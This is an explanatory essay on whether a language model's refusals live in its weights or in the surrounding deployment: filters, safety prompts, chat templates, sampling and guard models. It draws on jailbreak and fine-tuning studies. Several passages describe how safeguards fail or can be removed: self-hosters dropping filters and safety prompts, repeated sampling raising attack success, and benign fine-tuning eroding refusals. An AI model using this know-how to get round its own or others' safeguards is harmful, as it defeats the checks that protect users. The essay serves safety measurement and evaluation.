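# Does safety that holds only in the vendor's intended deployment belong to the model weights?

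## What ships with a model's weights, and what stays with the vendor?

A large language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines weights as the parameters that determine how a model generates outputs. A developer sets them by training, and they stay fixed until someone trains the model again. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, which Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) define in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* as models whose parameters the public can download. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

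People rarely use a model's weights alone. A chat service adds text before and around each message, picks the words of the answer from the probabilities that the weights produce, and often uses other software to check both the messages and the answers. The deployment context is everything around the weights when the model answers a request. The vendor context is the one the developer specifies, or uses in its own service and safety tests. The contexts in use are those in which people actually run the model, and for a downloaded model these may have little in common with the vendor context.

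Anthropic sells one set of weights as two products, which can treat the same request quite differently. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model with identical weights. Fable goes to the general public, with safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos goes to vetted people and organisations, with some of those safeguards relaxed. The 5.2 versions of November 2026 also share an underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

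### The path of one request

Suppose someone asks a hosted chat service for a program that steals the passwords saved in a web browser. Six components affect the response. All six are on the vendor's servers if the model is closed, but if the vendor publishes the weights, some components ship with them and others stay with the vendor.

| Component | What it does | Where it is once the developer publishes the weights |
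|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Checks the request | On the vendor's servers, or in a separate model that people can download |
| System prompt | Gives instructions ahead of the conversation | On the vendor's servers; sometimes a default version in the template file |
| Chat template | Wraps each message in fixed text and markers | In a replaceable file beside the weights |
| Weights | Turn the wrapped text into probabilities for what comes next | In the download itself |
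| Sampling settings | Control how the next piece of text is picked | In an editable file of defaults, or wherever the host sets them |
| Output filter | Checks the answer | On the vendor's servers, or in a separate model that people can download |

The input filter comes first. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it described its filters as classifiers, separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and stop the main model from responding. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged cybersecurity requests instead, and users were notified of the switch. So the answer to the password request might not come from Fable's weights. Filters can also work through other components, such as the system prompt. If a classifier finds that a user may be trying to generate malware, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to the prompt to steer the response.

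A system prompt is a block of instructions that whoever runs the model places before the conversation. When the instructions ask for safe behaviour, it is a safety prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps start every conversation with a system prompt, but updates to it do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests. Anthropic mentions safety instructions in the prompt it uses on claude.ai. A business that calls the same model through the API has to write its own, and it cannot always copy Anthropic's text, because Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models and also uses others that it keeps private.

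Next the service has to turn the conversation into something the weights can process. A chat model only continues a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), so the service uses a chat template to mark where the user's words stop and the assistant's begin. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that runs the best-known site for sharing models, gives the example of two models fine-tuned from the same base, Mistral-7B. One marks the start and end of each user message with a pair of instruction tags, while the other labels every message with the speaker's role. According to the guide, either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

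The chat template ships with an open-weight model but is stored outside the weights. Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template* describes it as a small program saved in a text file, in the same folder as the tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens). Anyone can open the file and edit it. Whoever runs the model can also write the first few words of the assistant's answer, which the model then continues. Hugging Face documents this as a convenient way to get answers in a fixed format.

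The model uses its weights and the input tokens to compute a probability for every possible next token. Whether the most likely continuation is a refusal or the first line of a password stealer depends on the weights and the input text.

Sampling turns the probabilities into an answer. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation until the answer ends. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely token. At any temperature above zero, the choice is partly random, so the model can refuse a request on one try and answer the same request on the next. Open releases often include a file of recommended settings, which the host can ignore.

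The last component is the output filter, which in current services often starts running before the answer is complete. In the GPT-Live-1 voice models of July 2026, OpenAI checks inputs and outputs during the conversation and can interrupt a response midway. With some of its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI also runs classifiers on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the weights produce as they process a text. These classifiers run while the model generates an answer and can stop it if it is unsafe. Although they use the model's internal activations, they are an addition to the serving system, and a copy of the weights would run without them.

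### How refusals get into the weights

Only one kind of protection along this path is stored in the weights. A newly pre-trained model has learned to continue text by training on a very large collection of it, and it does not reliably refuse harmful requests. Refusal training teaches it to do so. The developer trains the model further on conversations in which the assistant declines harmful requests, or has the model generate several answers and rewards the ones that decline. Each round shifts the weights slightly, until a refusal becomes the likely continuation of such requests. The resulting tendency is spread over the same weights that produce recipes and computer code, so the finished file contains no list of banned topics that someone could read or delete.

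For example, OpenAI trained its two open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, to refuse by deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about written safety policies before it answers, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI also trained them on its own chat format, harmony, which distinguishes system, developer, user, assistant and tool messages and ranks them in that order when instructions conflict. The weights therefore also carry a learned habit of following the system prompt over the user, but this does nothing for safety until somebody writes a system prompt that asks for it. OpenAI had earlier filtered some harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pre-training data, so that protection is in the weights too, in the form of missing knowledge.

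Closed models also go through refusal training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that both open and closed models can have safeguards that refuse harmful requests, and that the difference is how easily people can remove them. OpenAI describes a layered approach for its hosted models: trained refusals, then system-level safety classifiers, then detection and disruption of abuse after the fact.

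A downloaded model lacks most of these layers. A developer that hosts its model can monitor use, limit or revoke access, and update the safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the developer can do none of this for downloaded copies. Tse and colleagues write that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a "model card, rather than a system card" because other people will build the systems around the model, and some of them will need extra safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own products.

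### What a guard model takes in and returns

Developers can publish a filter too. A guard model is a separate classifier that checks requests or answers so that the surrounding software can block them. The best-known example is Meta's Llama Guard. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) built the first version by fine-tuning Llama2-7b, a general-purpose language model, on part of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses that Meta's in-house testers labelled.

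Each call to Llama Guard includes a numbered list of forbidden categories with their descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation, and the required format for the verdict. The model replies "safe" or "unsafe", and if the text is unsafe, it adds a line with the codes of the violated categories. Inan and colleagues also derive a score from the probability of that first word, so a host can choose how strict the filter should be.

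Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters and runs on a single GPU. The host checks a request by sending the conversation without the assistant's answer, and checks an answer by sending it with the request for context. For the password stealer, Llama Guard 4 should output "unsafe" and the code for non-violent crimes, the category under which Meta lists malware. The host can change the verdict by rewriting categories or leaving some out.

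Llama Guard only classifies text. Other software has to call it, read the verdict and withhold any text it flags, and nothing in the main model's weights makes that happen. Meta's *Llama Protections* offers the protection tools as separate downloads and recommends that developers filter all inputs and outputs, but anyone who downloads a Llama model and ignores this still has a working chatbot. The same holds for gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that OpenAI published separately from the gpt-oss models and presented as part of a layered defence. Tse and colleagues class guard models as add-ons that anyone with the weights can trivially disable, but still consider them useful, chiefly against accidental misuse and unsophisticated attackers.

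### How people make derivatives

A derivative is a model that someone makes from a released one, the parent, and there are several ways to make it.

Fine-tuning continues the parent's training on new examples, such as legal documents or a company's customer emails. The derivative starts with the parent's exact numbers, and the new training changes them, often only slightly. Llama Guard is itself a fine-tuned derivative of Llama2-7b. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number, so the result has several parents and matches none of them exactly.

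Distillation trains a second model to imitate a first model's answers to many requests, so it can be done even when the first model's weights never leave the vendor's servers. Anthropic runs classifiers on Fable 5 to catch large-scale attempts, partly out of concern that the resulting models could lack appropriate safeguards. The second model learns from the text the service returned, which reflects the system prompt and the filters as well as the weights.

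Other changes are smaller, such as quantization, which stores each weight with less precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* stresses that a person can make a derivative of an open-weight model without the original developer helping or knowing about it. That person also decides what accompanies the new weights, and may keep the parent model's chat template, write another, or publish the model with no system prompt.

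### The same requests, two results

The usual measure of this kind of safety is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer, so a lower rate is safer. Testers send a fixed set of requests, and a human or a second language model grades each reply. Some developers report the complement. OpenAI gives the share of gpt-oss answers that its graders did not find unsafe, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the share of attacks that the model refused, so a score of 97 percent corresponds to an attack success rate of 3 percent. Developers also differ in which safeguards they leave on during tests. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests to Astra without the system-level safeguards, while Anthropic sometimes tests Mythos and sometimes Fable, and states which.

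In a hypothetical case, a developer sends its model 1,000 harmful requests, using both filters, a safety prompt, and its own template and sampling settings. Twenty requests get a harmful answer, so the developer reports an attack success rate of 2 percent. It then publishes the weights and the template. A software firm downloads both, fine-tunes the weights on its support tickets, and hosts the result with the original template but no safety prompt or filters. When the firm's model receives the same 1,000 requests, 240 get a harmful answer.

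The two published rates, 2 percent and 24 percent, don't show whether the fine-tuning caused the gap between them. The new training may have shifted the weights that made refusals likely, in which case the copy has lost safety that the parent's weights had. But the parent's weights, served without the safety prompt and the filters, might also have given about 240 harmful answers. In that case, the fine-tuning did not reduce safety by this measure, and most of the safety in the developer's report came from components that the firm never received. The gap could also be due partly to the training and partly to the missing components.

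## Which quantity does a claim about a model's safety refer to?

The developer's 2 percent and the software firm's 24 percent are both attack success rates, but they describe different weights in different contexts. Some notation helps to keep the two apart. Let w stand for a set of weights and c for a deployment context. Then R(w, c) is the expected share of harmful requests that w answers harmfully in c:

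R(w, c) = the average, over harmful requests, of the probability that w gives a harmful answer in context c

A test only estimates R, because sampling is partly random and testers can send only some of the requests they care about. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing two attack success rates means comparing two estimands, and that the comparison means little unless the estimands are comparable. In their notation, a system's response depends on the prompt and on configuration parameters such as the system prompt and temperature, but they omit the parameters when they consider only one configuration. This is harmless within a single experiment, but it becomes misleading when someone repeats the result as "the model refuses 98 percent of harmful requests" without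 stating the configuration.

R also depends on the set of requests, the judge that grades the answers, and the number of attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three open-weight models. The success rate was 96.0 percent when they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7 percent when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. Many of the answers they checked only translated the request back into English.

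The result also depended on the number of attempts. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2-7B each of the 50 original requests once, it answered none. They then sent each request 100 times at the default temperature of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. All 50 requests succeeded by the refusal-phrase count, and half succeeded by the language-model judge. From here on, R is based on one attempt per request, with the same requests and judge throughout.

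### Four estimands

Even for one fixed set of weights, "the model's safety" can mean at least four things.

| Estimand | Question | Who needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| R in the vendor context | How often does the developer's own service answer harmfully? | Customers of the service and its regulators |
| R for the bare model | How often do the weights answer harmfully with no system prompt or filter? | People who download or fine-tune the weights |
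| Average of R over contexts in use | How often do harmful requests succeed across everyone who runs the model? | Policymakers who want to estimate total harm |
| Maximum of R over contexts a user could create | How often can harmful requests succeed when the user picks the context? | A developer deciding whether to release the weights |

In the vendor context, R describes a product. MLCommons runs its safety benchmark, AILuminate, on this basis. *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes the system under test as a complete chatbot with every setting fixed, including the temperature and the system prompt. Under its rule, any change that affects how the chatbot gets from prompt to response makes it a different system, so the software firm would need a new test even if it had not changed the developer's weights.

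A vendor can also deploy the same weights in several contexts. Anthropic sells one set of weights as both Fable and Mythos, so "R in the vendor context" has at least two values for those weights.

### The bare model still has a context

The second estimand seems the natural candidate for the safety of the weights themselves because it leaves out the prompts and filters. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* reports something close to it, grading "bare models", which have no external guardrails, separately from "AI systems", which may have them. Some models appear in both groups, and MLCommons advises readers to rely on the grade for the configuration they use. But MLCommons still grades each bare model in a particular context, its "default configuration".

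Anyone who tests a model has to decide which tokens go around the request and how to pick an answer from the probabilities. Sending the request as plain text, without a chat template, is still a choice of input format, and always picking the most likely token is still a choice of sampling setting. Even "no system prompt" is ambiguous, because some template files insert a default system prompt when the user supplies none. One tester may leave the default in while another removes it, and both could call the result a bare-model score.

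Sampling settings may not matter much for a single answer. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 sampling configurations. The success rate for one answer stayed near 20 percent, except at the highest temperatures. Those are old models, though, and the experiment didn't vary the chat template.

Some differences in context are also easy to miss. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government AI institutes. Its guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), lists misconfigured chat templates among the faults that can change a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to see in average scores. Answers can vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. The guide mainly covers capability tests and excludes safeguard testing, but its advice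 to record the sampling settings, the provider and the state of the safeguards applies just as well to tests of refusals.

A bare-model score is still useful because it is the closest of the four to what people get when they download the weights and add nothing. It should come with a description of the template and sampling settings.

### The average changes when usage changes

The third estimand weights each context by how common it is:

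average R = (share of harmful requests sent in context 1) × R(w, context 1) + (share sent in context 2) × R(w, context 2) + ...

Suppose the developer's own weights give harmful answers to 2 percent of harmful requests in the vendor's service and 22 percent in bare copies, which run without the safety prompt and filters. If 90 percent of harmful requests go through the vendor's service and the rest go to bare copies, the average rate of harmful answers is 4 percent. If a popular app then switches to a bare copy and the split becomes half and half, the average rises to 12 percent, although the weights are unchanged. The increase matters for estimating total harm, but it doesn't mean that the weights have become less safe. The average could also fall without any retraining if enough hosts installed a guard model.

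How common a deployment context is also needs a definition. A single large host may handle more requests than thousands of hobbyists, so averaging over requests can give a very different result from averaging over deployments. An estimate of total harm should weight each context by its share of harmful requests. These requests may be concentrated in contexts without filters, because people who want harmful answers have a reason to look for such contexts. Estimating the shares requires evidence about how people run the model.

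People also choose which model to use, which makes models harder to compare. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) separates a model's value in a given context from its average value if the full target population used it. A derivative that attracts people looking for an uncensored model could produce more harmful answers than its parent partly because of who uses it. To compare them fairly, an evaluator would apply the same usage shares to both.

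Some evaluations average over contexts to remove noise. *Measured or Real?* (2026) does this with prompt configurations, each of which combines one wording of the instructions with one order of the answer options, and its target is the mean over all of them. Averaging makes sense when nobody cares which wording the tester used, but it makes less sense for a filter, which someone chooses to install or leave out. An average over filtered and unfiltered copies is a poor guide for a host deciding whether to install one.

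A test in five contexts also leaves open whether the result describes those five or the wider population they came from. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same point about test questions. An accuracy score can describe performance on a fixed benchmark or on the larger population of similar questions, and the second claim is more uncertain. NIST found that some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed benchmark but not on the larger population.

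### The worst context a user can create

The maximum depends on what the user controls. An API customer can't switch off the vendor's filters, while someone with the weights can change everything around them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.2 against prompt-based jailbreaks and found it potentially more robust than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. It added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards however well the model resists such attacks. A test of prompt-based attacks therefore covers only part of what a downloader can do.

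Fine-tuning doesn't count towards this maximum, because it produces new weights instead of a new context. A developer deciding whether to release a model should also worry about the risk from fine-tuning, but should estimate it separately.

A developer would learn very little from a maximum over literally all contexts. A user could paste working malware into the system prompt and ask the model to repeat it. Many models that can copy text might do so, and R could approach 100 percent however good their refusal training was. To be useful, the maximum must exclude some contexts, such as those that already contain the harmful information. Even then, testers can try only some of the allowed contexts, so the worst result they find is in effect a lower bound on that maximum.

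Trying many contexts also means making many attempts, and the two are easy to confuse. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an earlier comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, in which Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89 percent and Greedy Coordinate Gradient had 31 percent. But for Generation Exploitation, the experimenters generated 392 answers to each request, eight in each of 49 sampling configurations, and picked the highest-scoring one. For Greedy Coordinate Gradient, they generated one answer in one configuration. If each answer has an independent 1 percent chance of being harmful, 392 attempts produce at least one harmful answer about 98 percent of the time.

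When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 answers from a single configuration, repetition alone raised the success rate considerably, especially at higher temperatures. A search for the worst context therefore needs a control that makes the same number of attempts in a single context.

The 89 percent also differs from the maximum of R because Generation Exploitation could use a different configuration for each request, while the maximum of R uses one context for all of them. If one context unlocks half of the requests and another unlocks the other half, R is 50 percent in each, but a user who tries both unlocks all the requests.

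### Inheritance as a comparison

Write w for the parent's weights and w′ for the derivative's. Whether the derivative has inherited the parent's safety depends on the difference

R(w′, c′) − R(w, c)

where c′ is the context for the derivative and c is the context for the parent. The derivative has inherited the parent's safety, for that pair of contexts, if the difference is no larger than a margin chosen in advance. A negative difference means that the derivative is safer.

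The software firm's 24 percent is 22 percentage points worse than the parent's 2 percent in the vendor context, so by that comparison the firm's model did not inherit the parent's safety. It is only 2 points worse than the parent's 22 percent without the safety prompt and filters, a difference that could be chance in a test of 1,000 requests. A statement that names only the derivative's context is compatible with both conclusions because it doesn't specify which parent figure to use. Further measurements are needed to determine how much of the 22-point gap comes from the new weights and how much from the missing components.

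"The same context" is ambiguous when the derivative has its own chat template. A host who wants to swap one weights file for another in an existing service should test both models with that service's template, while a user who will follow each developer's instructions should test each model with its own. The International Network makes a similar distinction for capability tests. It recommends always scoring answers the same way, but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to learn what each model can do.

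Identical scoring rules don't guarantee a fair comparison either. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

(share of harmful answers the judge catches) × (true rate) + (share of safe answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − true rate)

In one example, two systems both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is 80 percent accurate on each. But it labels 46 percent of one system's answers harmful and 60 percent of the other's, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. Fine-tuning can change a model's writing style, so a derivative could look less safe than its parent for this reason alone.

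The difference may also lack construct validity, psychologists' term for whether a measure captures what people take it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the idea to language model benchmarks. A comparison across two contexts has poor construct validity as a test of whether fine-tuning damaged the weights, because it also includes the effect of the missing prompt and filters.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) includes the criterion that different measurements of the same underlying property should tend to agree. By that criterion, if vendor-context scores and bare-model scores both reflect the safety of the weights, they should rank a dozen models in roughly the same order. If the rankings differ a lot, the vendor-context scores probably depend heavily on what surrounds the weights.

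### The parallel with medicine

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because patients often stop taking a drug or add another one. The International Council for Harmonisation, a body of regulators and drug companies, finished a guideline on estimands in 2019, and the FDA published the American edition, *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, in 2021. The guideline defines an estimand as a precise description of the treatment effect that matches the clinical question. Trialists following it should specify the treatment, the patients, the outcome and how they will summarise it. They should also decide how to handle events after treatment starts that affect the meaning of the results, such as a patient taking extra medication.

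The guideline describes several strategies for this. Under a treatment policy strategy, trialists use the patient's outcome whether or not the patient took the extra medication. If they do the same for patients who stop treatment, they estimate the effect of prescribing the drug, whatever patients do afterwards. Under a hypothetical strategy, trialists estimate what the outcome would have been in another scenario, such as one where the extra medication was not available. The scenario could also be one where everyone takes the drug as directed, but the FDA considers this poorly defined unless someone explains how the patients who stopped could have continued.

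If the weights are the drug and a guard model is the extra medication, the average over contexts in use resembles the treatment policy estimand, and the bare-model estimand resembles the hypothetical one without extra medication. The vendor context is closer to a treatment that trialists define from the start as one drug added to another. The guideline calls for choosing the estimand that fits the question and doesn't single one out as the true effect. It also includes a warning that naive comparisons between data sources with different estimands could be misleading.

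The FDA also warns that two treatments can look alike because patients in both groups took other medication. A strong filter can likewise make a parent model and its derivative look alike. Suppose the two models give harmful answers 20 and 60 percent of the time without a filter. If the filter stops 95 percent of them from each model, the rates fall to 1 and 3 percent.

Medical researchers already distinguish efficacy, whether a treatment works under ideal conditions, from effectiveness, whether it works in ordinary practice. *Efficacy, effectiveness, and behavior change trials in exercise research* frames the distinction in terms of adherence, with efficacy measured among people who followed the treatment and effectiveness among everyone offered it. R in the vendor context is like efficacy because it describes what happens when everything the vendor specifies is in place. The average over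 contexts in use is like effectiveness because hosts can ignore the vendor's recommendations.

The distinction goes back to a 1967 paper by Schwartz and Lellouch. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* describes their example, which also helps with inheritance. Researchers want to test a drug that patients take for 30 days to make radiotherapy work better. To find out whether the drug itself has an effect, they make the control group wait 30 days for radiotherapy too. To find out whether doctors should use the drug, they give the control group radiotherapy at once, as doctors normally would. Testing a parent model and its derivative in the same context is like the first design and isolates the effect of changing the weights. Testing each model in the context where people run it is like the second design and shows the practical difference between them.

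Real trials usually fall between the two designs, and their labels are unreliable. *Differences between the real and the desired worlds* rated 844 trials on a scale from efficacy to effectiveness and put nearly 90 percent in the two middle categories. The same is likely true of model tests, since a tester can keep the vendor's template but drop its filter, or keep both and change the temperature.

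The parallel with medicine fails in several places, and one difference helps people who test models. A patient who took extra medication can't go back and do without it, so hypothetical estimands in medicine rest on strong assumptions. But a tester who has the weights can send the same request with the filter on and then off. Outsiders usually can't do this with a closed model, because the vendor controls the filters.

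Patients also rarely try to make their medicine fail, but some users deliberately choose a context in which the model is less likely to refuse. None of the guideline's strategies involves finding the conditions under which a treatment does worst, so the guideline has no real equivalent to the maximum of R. Someone who removes a filter may also use the model's answers to harm other people, whereas patients who skip a drug mostly endanger themselves. A good average result is therefore less reassuring for a model than for most drugs.

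The biggest difference is that people who take a drug irregularly still take the same compound, while a derivative has new weights. A biosimilar, which is a near-copy of an existing biological drug, is a closer comparison. The guideline suggests that researchers looking for differences between such products in a trial can choose an estimand that is especially sensitive to those differences. For a parent model and its derivative, that would usually mean comparing them without a strong filter.

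## How does the measured loss of safety change with the context of comparison?

Testers can isolate the effect of new weights by running a parent model and its derivative in the same context, but the result depends on which context they choose. In one 2024 experiment, the measured loss of safety was about 1 percentage point in one context and 22 in another, with the same two sets of weights. The choice of context can also change which of two derivatives looks safer.

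### One fine-tuned model in five templates

Harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. Several research groups had reported this by 2024, but they had used the same template for fine-tuning and testing. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues varied the two templates separately in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024).

They took Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned it on grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. They used five templates, with three random seeds for each (the seed fixes the random choices in a training run), and tested the resulting models in the same five templates. A template here means all the text around the user's request, including both the chat template and the system prompt.

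For the harmful requests, Lyu and colleagues built a set called DirectHarm4. It has 400 direct requests, 100 each about malware, illegal drugs, phishing and disinformation. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. These are the attack success rates for the parent and for the model that they fine-tuned in the plain chat template:

| Template during the test | Text around the request | Parent (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Change (points) |
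|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt (chat:llama) | Meta's safety prompt and instruction tags | 0.00 | 1.08 | +1.08 |
| Plain chat (chat:vanilla) | Instruction tags, no system prompt | 2.75 | 11.00 | +8.25 |
| Alpaca chat (chat:alpaca) | A generic "write a response" instruction and the tags | 4.75 | 20.50 | +15.75 |
| Alpaca text (text:alpaca) | The generic instruction without the tags | 16.25 | 33.50 | +17.25 |
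| Plain text (text:vanilla) | Only the labels "Question" and "Answer" | 11.75 | 34.08 | +22.33 |

With a margin of 2 points, the derivative inherits its parent's safety under the safety prompt but not in the other four templates. Other researchers had fine-tuned and tested Llama 2-Chat in the Alpaca text template, so people did use it, even though text templates may seem an odd way to run a chat model.

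Meta's default also changed. Meta used the safety prompt in all the evaluations in its technical report on Llama 2-Chat, and then released it as the default system prompt. A later update removed that default, trading some safety for helpfulness, so what people got was then closer to the plain chat template. For the same two models, a comparison in the vendor context would therefore have shown a loss of about 1 point at launch and perhaps 8 points after the update.

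The figures for the safety prompt are small enough that they should be interpreted with some care. Elsewhere in the paper, Lyu and colleagues give the two rates as 0.75 and 1.83 percent instead of 0.00 and 1.08, although the difference is 1.08 points in both cases.

The measured loss also depends on the type of request. On AdvBench, an older set of 520 direct requests, the fine-tuned model's rate in plain chat was only 0.26 percent, against 0.19 percent for the parent. Lyu and colleagues chose the four categories in DirectHarm4 because fine-tuned models often failed on them, so its rates are probably higher than they would be on a broader set of requests.

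The safety prompt also protected the fine-tuned model less well than its parent against a stronger attack. Lyu and colleagues took 100 harmful requests with added character strings that other researchers had optimised to break Llama 2-Chat. Under the safety prompt, these attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time on the parent and 15 percent on the fine-tuned model, so the 1-point loss is specific to direct requests.

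### Fine-tuning without the safety prompt

Lyu and colleagues found that a model deployed with a safety prompt stays safer if it is fine-tuned without that prompt. Attack success rose from 0.00 to 18.08 percent when they both fine-tuned and tested with Meta's safety prompt, but only to 1.08 percent when they fine-tuned in plain chat and added the prompt for the test.

They call this second approach "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". It makes the model only slightly less useful. Under the safety prompt, the model they trained in plain chat solved 30.0 percent of the maths problems, compared with 33.5 percent for the model trained with that prompt and 6.5 percent for the parent. The approach also worked with other safety prompts. With one that places a reminder to be responsible before and after the request, attack success was 0.17 percent.

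In each of the three chat-format tests, the least safe of the five fine-tuned models was the one trained in that format, so the models' safety ranking depends on the test. The model trained with the safety prompt is safer than the one trained without it when both are tested in plain chat (6.83 against 11.00 percent), but far less safe when both are tested under the safety prompt (18.08 against 1.08 percent).

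Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and data. The next table gives attack success on DirectHarm4, before and after fine-tuning. All results except those in the first row come from single runs.

| Parent and training data | Trained and tested in plain chat (%) | Trained in plain chat, tested with safety prompt (%) | Trained and tested with safety prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
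| Llama-2-7b-chat, GSM8K | 2.75 → 11.00 | 0.00 → 1.08 | 0.00 → 18.08 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, OpenOrca | 2.75 → 36.25 | 0.75 → 2.50 | 0.75 → 21.50 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, GSM8K | 50.00 → 77.25 | 4.50 → 19.00 | 4.50 → 48.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 27.25 → 22.75 | 0.75 → 4.50 | 0.75 → 27.00 |

OpenOrca is a large set of general questions with worked answers. In all four rows, training without the safety prompt and testing with it gave a much lower rate of harmful answers than using the prompt for both. But Mistral's loss of safety under the safety prompt was still 14.5 points. The Mistral parent also gave harmful answers to half of the requests in plain chat, so its low rate under the safety prompt was mostly due to the prompt.

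With GPT-3.5 Turbo, even the direction of the change depends on the template. The fine-tuned model looks safer than its parent in plain chat, though the 4.5-point fall in harmful answers could be chance in a test of 400 requests. It looks less safe under the safety prompt, where harmful answers rose from 3 to 18, probably not by chance. OpenAI runs both the fine-tuning and the model on its own servers, so outsiders can't tell whether anything besides the weights changed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, saw GPT-4o-mini become safer on average after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. They suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during fine-tuning or when the model answers.

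A common remedy is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. When Lyu and colleagues added 2,483 harmful requests with safe responses to the maths problems, attack success in plain chat fell to 0.25 percent on DirectHarm4. They then wrote 100 harmful requests that begin like maths problems. The model with the extra refusal training answered 14 percent of these harmfully in plain chat and 28 percent in Alpaca chat, compared with 4 percent for the original parent in both formats. A test with direct requests in plain chat would have missed this loss.

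Training without the safety prompt is good advice for a firm that controls its own template. Lyu and colleagues assume this kind of deployment, in which an attacker can only type requests into a template the host has fixed. But the method doesn't restore the parent model's refusals in other contexts. If the firm publishes the fine-tuned weights, anyone who leaves out the safety prompt gets the 11 percent model, or the 34 percent model if they also leave out the chat format.

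### Splitting the gap between weights and context

Suppose Meta reports the parent's rate under the safety prompt as 0.00 percent, and a host fine-tunes the model on maths problems, runs it in the Alpaca text template and reports 33.50 percent. The first table has all four rates needed to calculate how much of the gap comes from the new weights and how much from the new template.

One way to divide the increase in attack success between the weights and the context is to change the weights first. Under the safety prompt, the new weights raise attack success from 0.00 to 1.08 percent. Switching to the Alpaca text template then raises it to 33.50 percent. In this order, the weights account for 1.08 percentage points of the increase and the context for 32.42.

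But the template could just as well change first. Switching to the Alpaca text template raises the parent's rate from 0.00 to 16.25 percent, and switching to the new weights then raises the rate to 33.50 percent. In this order, the context accounts for 16.25 points of the increase and the weights for 17.25. Both calculations are correct, but the weights account for about 3 percent of the increase when they change first and just over half when the template does.

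The two answers differ because the causes interact: the new weights do more damage in one template than in the other. In the notation from earlier, with c for the safety prompt and c′ for the Alpaca text template, the interaction is

R(w′, c′) − R(w′, c) − R(w, c′) + R(w, c) = 33.50 − 1.08 − 16.25 + 0.00 = 16.17

Changing only the weights produces a loss of 1.08 points, and changing only the context produces a loss of 16.25. Another 16.17 points appear only when both change. Averaging over the two orders in which the weights and context can be changed attributes about 9.2 points to the weights and 24.3 to the context, but this divides the interaction in half by convention. The four measurements don't show that half of it belongs to the weights.

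Geneticists had this argument long before language models existed. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), by the geneticist Lewontin, considers attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment. Lewontin wrote that if two men build a wall by laying bricks side by side, it is fair to count how many each one laid. But if one man only prepares mortar for the other, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick can't show who contributed more. Lewontin argued that when causes interact, nobody can assign separate amounts of a single result to each of them.

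The usual way around this is to study variation across a population instead of a single case. For example, an analysis of variance estimates how much of the variation in height is associated with differences in genes, a share geneticists call heritability. Lewontin objected that heritability depends on which genes and environments are common in the population, so it describes that population and doesn't separate the causes.

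The same thing happens with the four attack success rates. Suppose the two models are tested equally often with each template. If half of the tests use the safety prompt and half use the Alpaca text template, the average difference between the models accounts for about 11 percent of the variance in the rates. If 90 percent of the tests use the safety prompt, the difference accounts for about 3 percent, even though the weights are the same.

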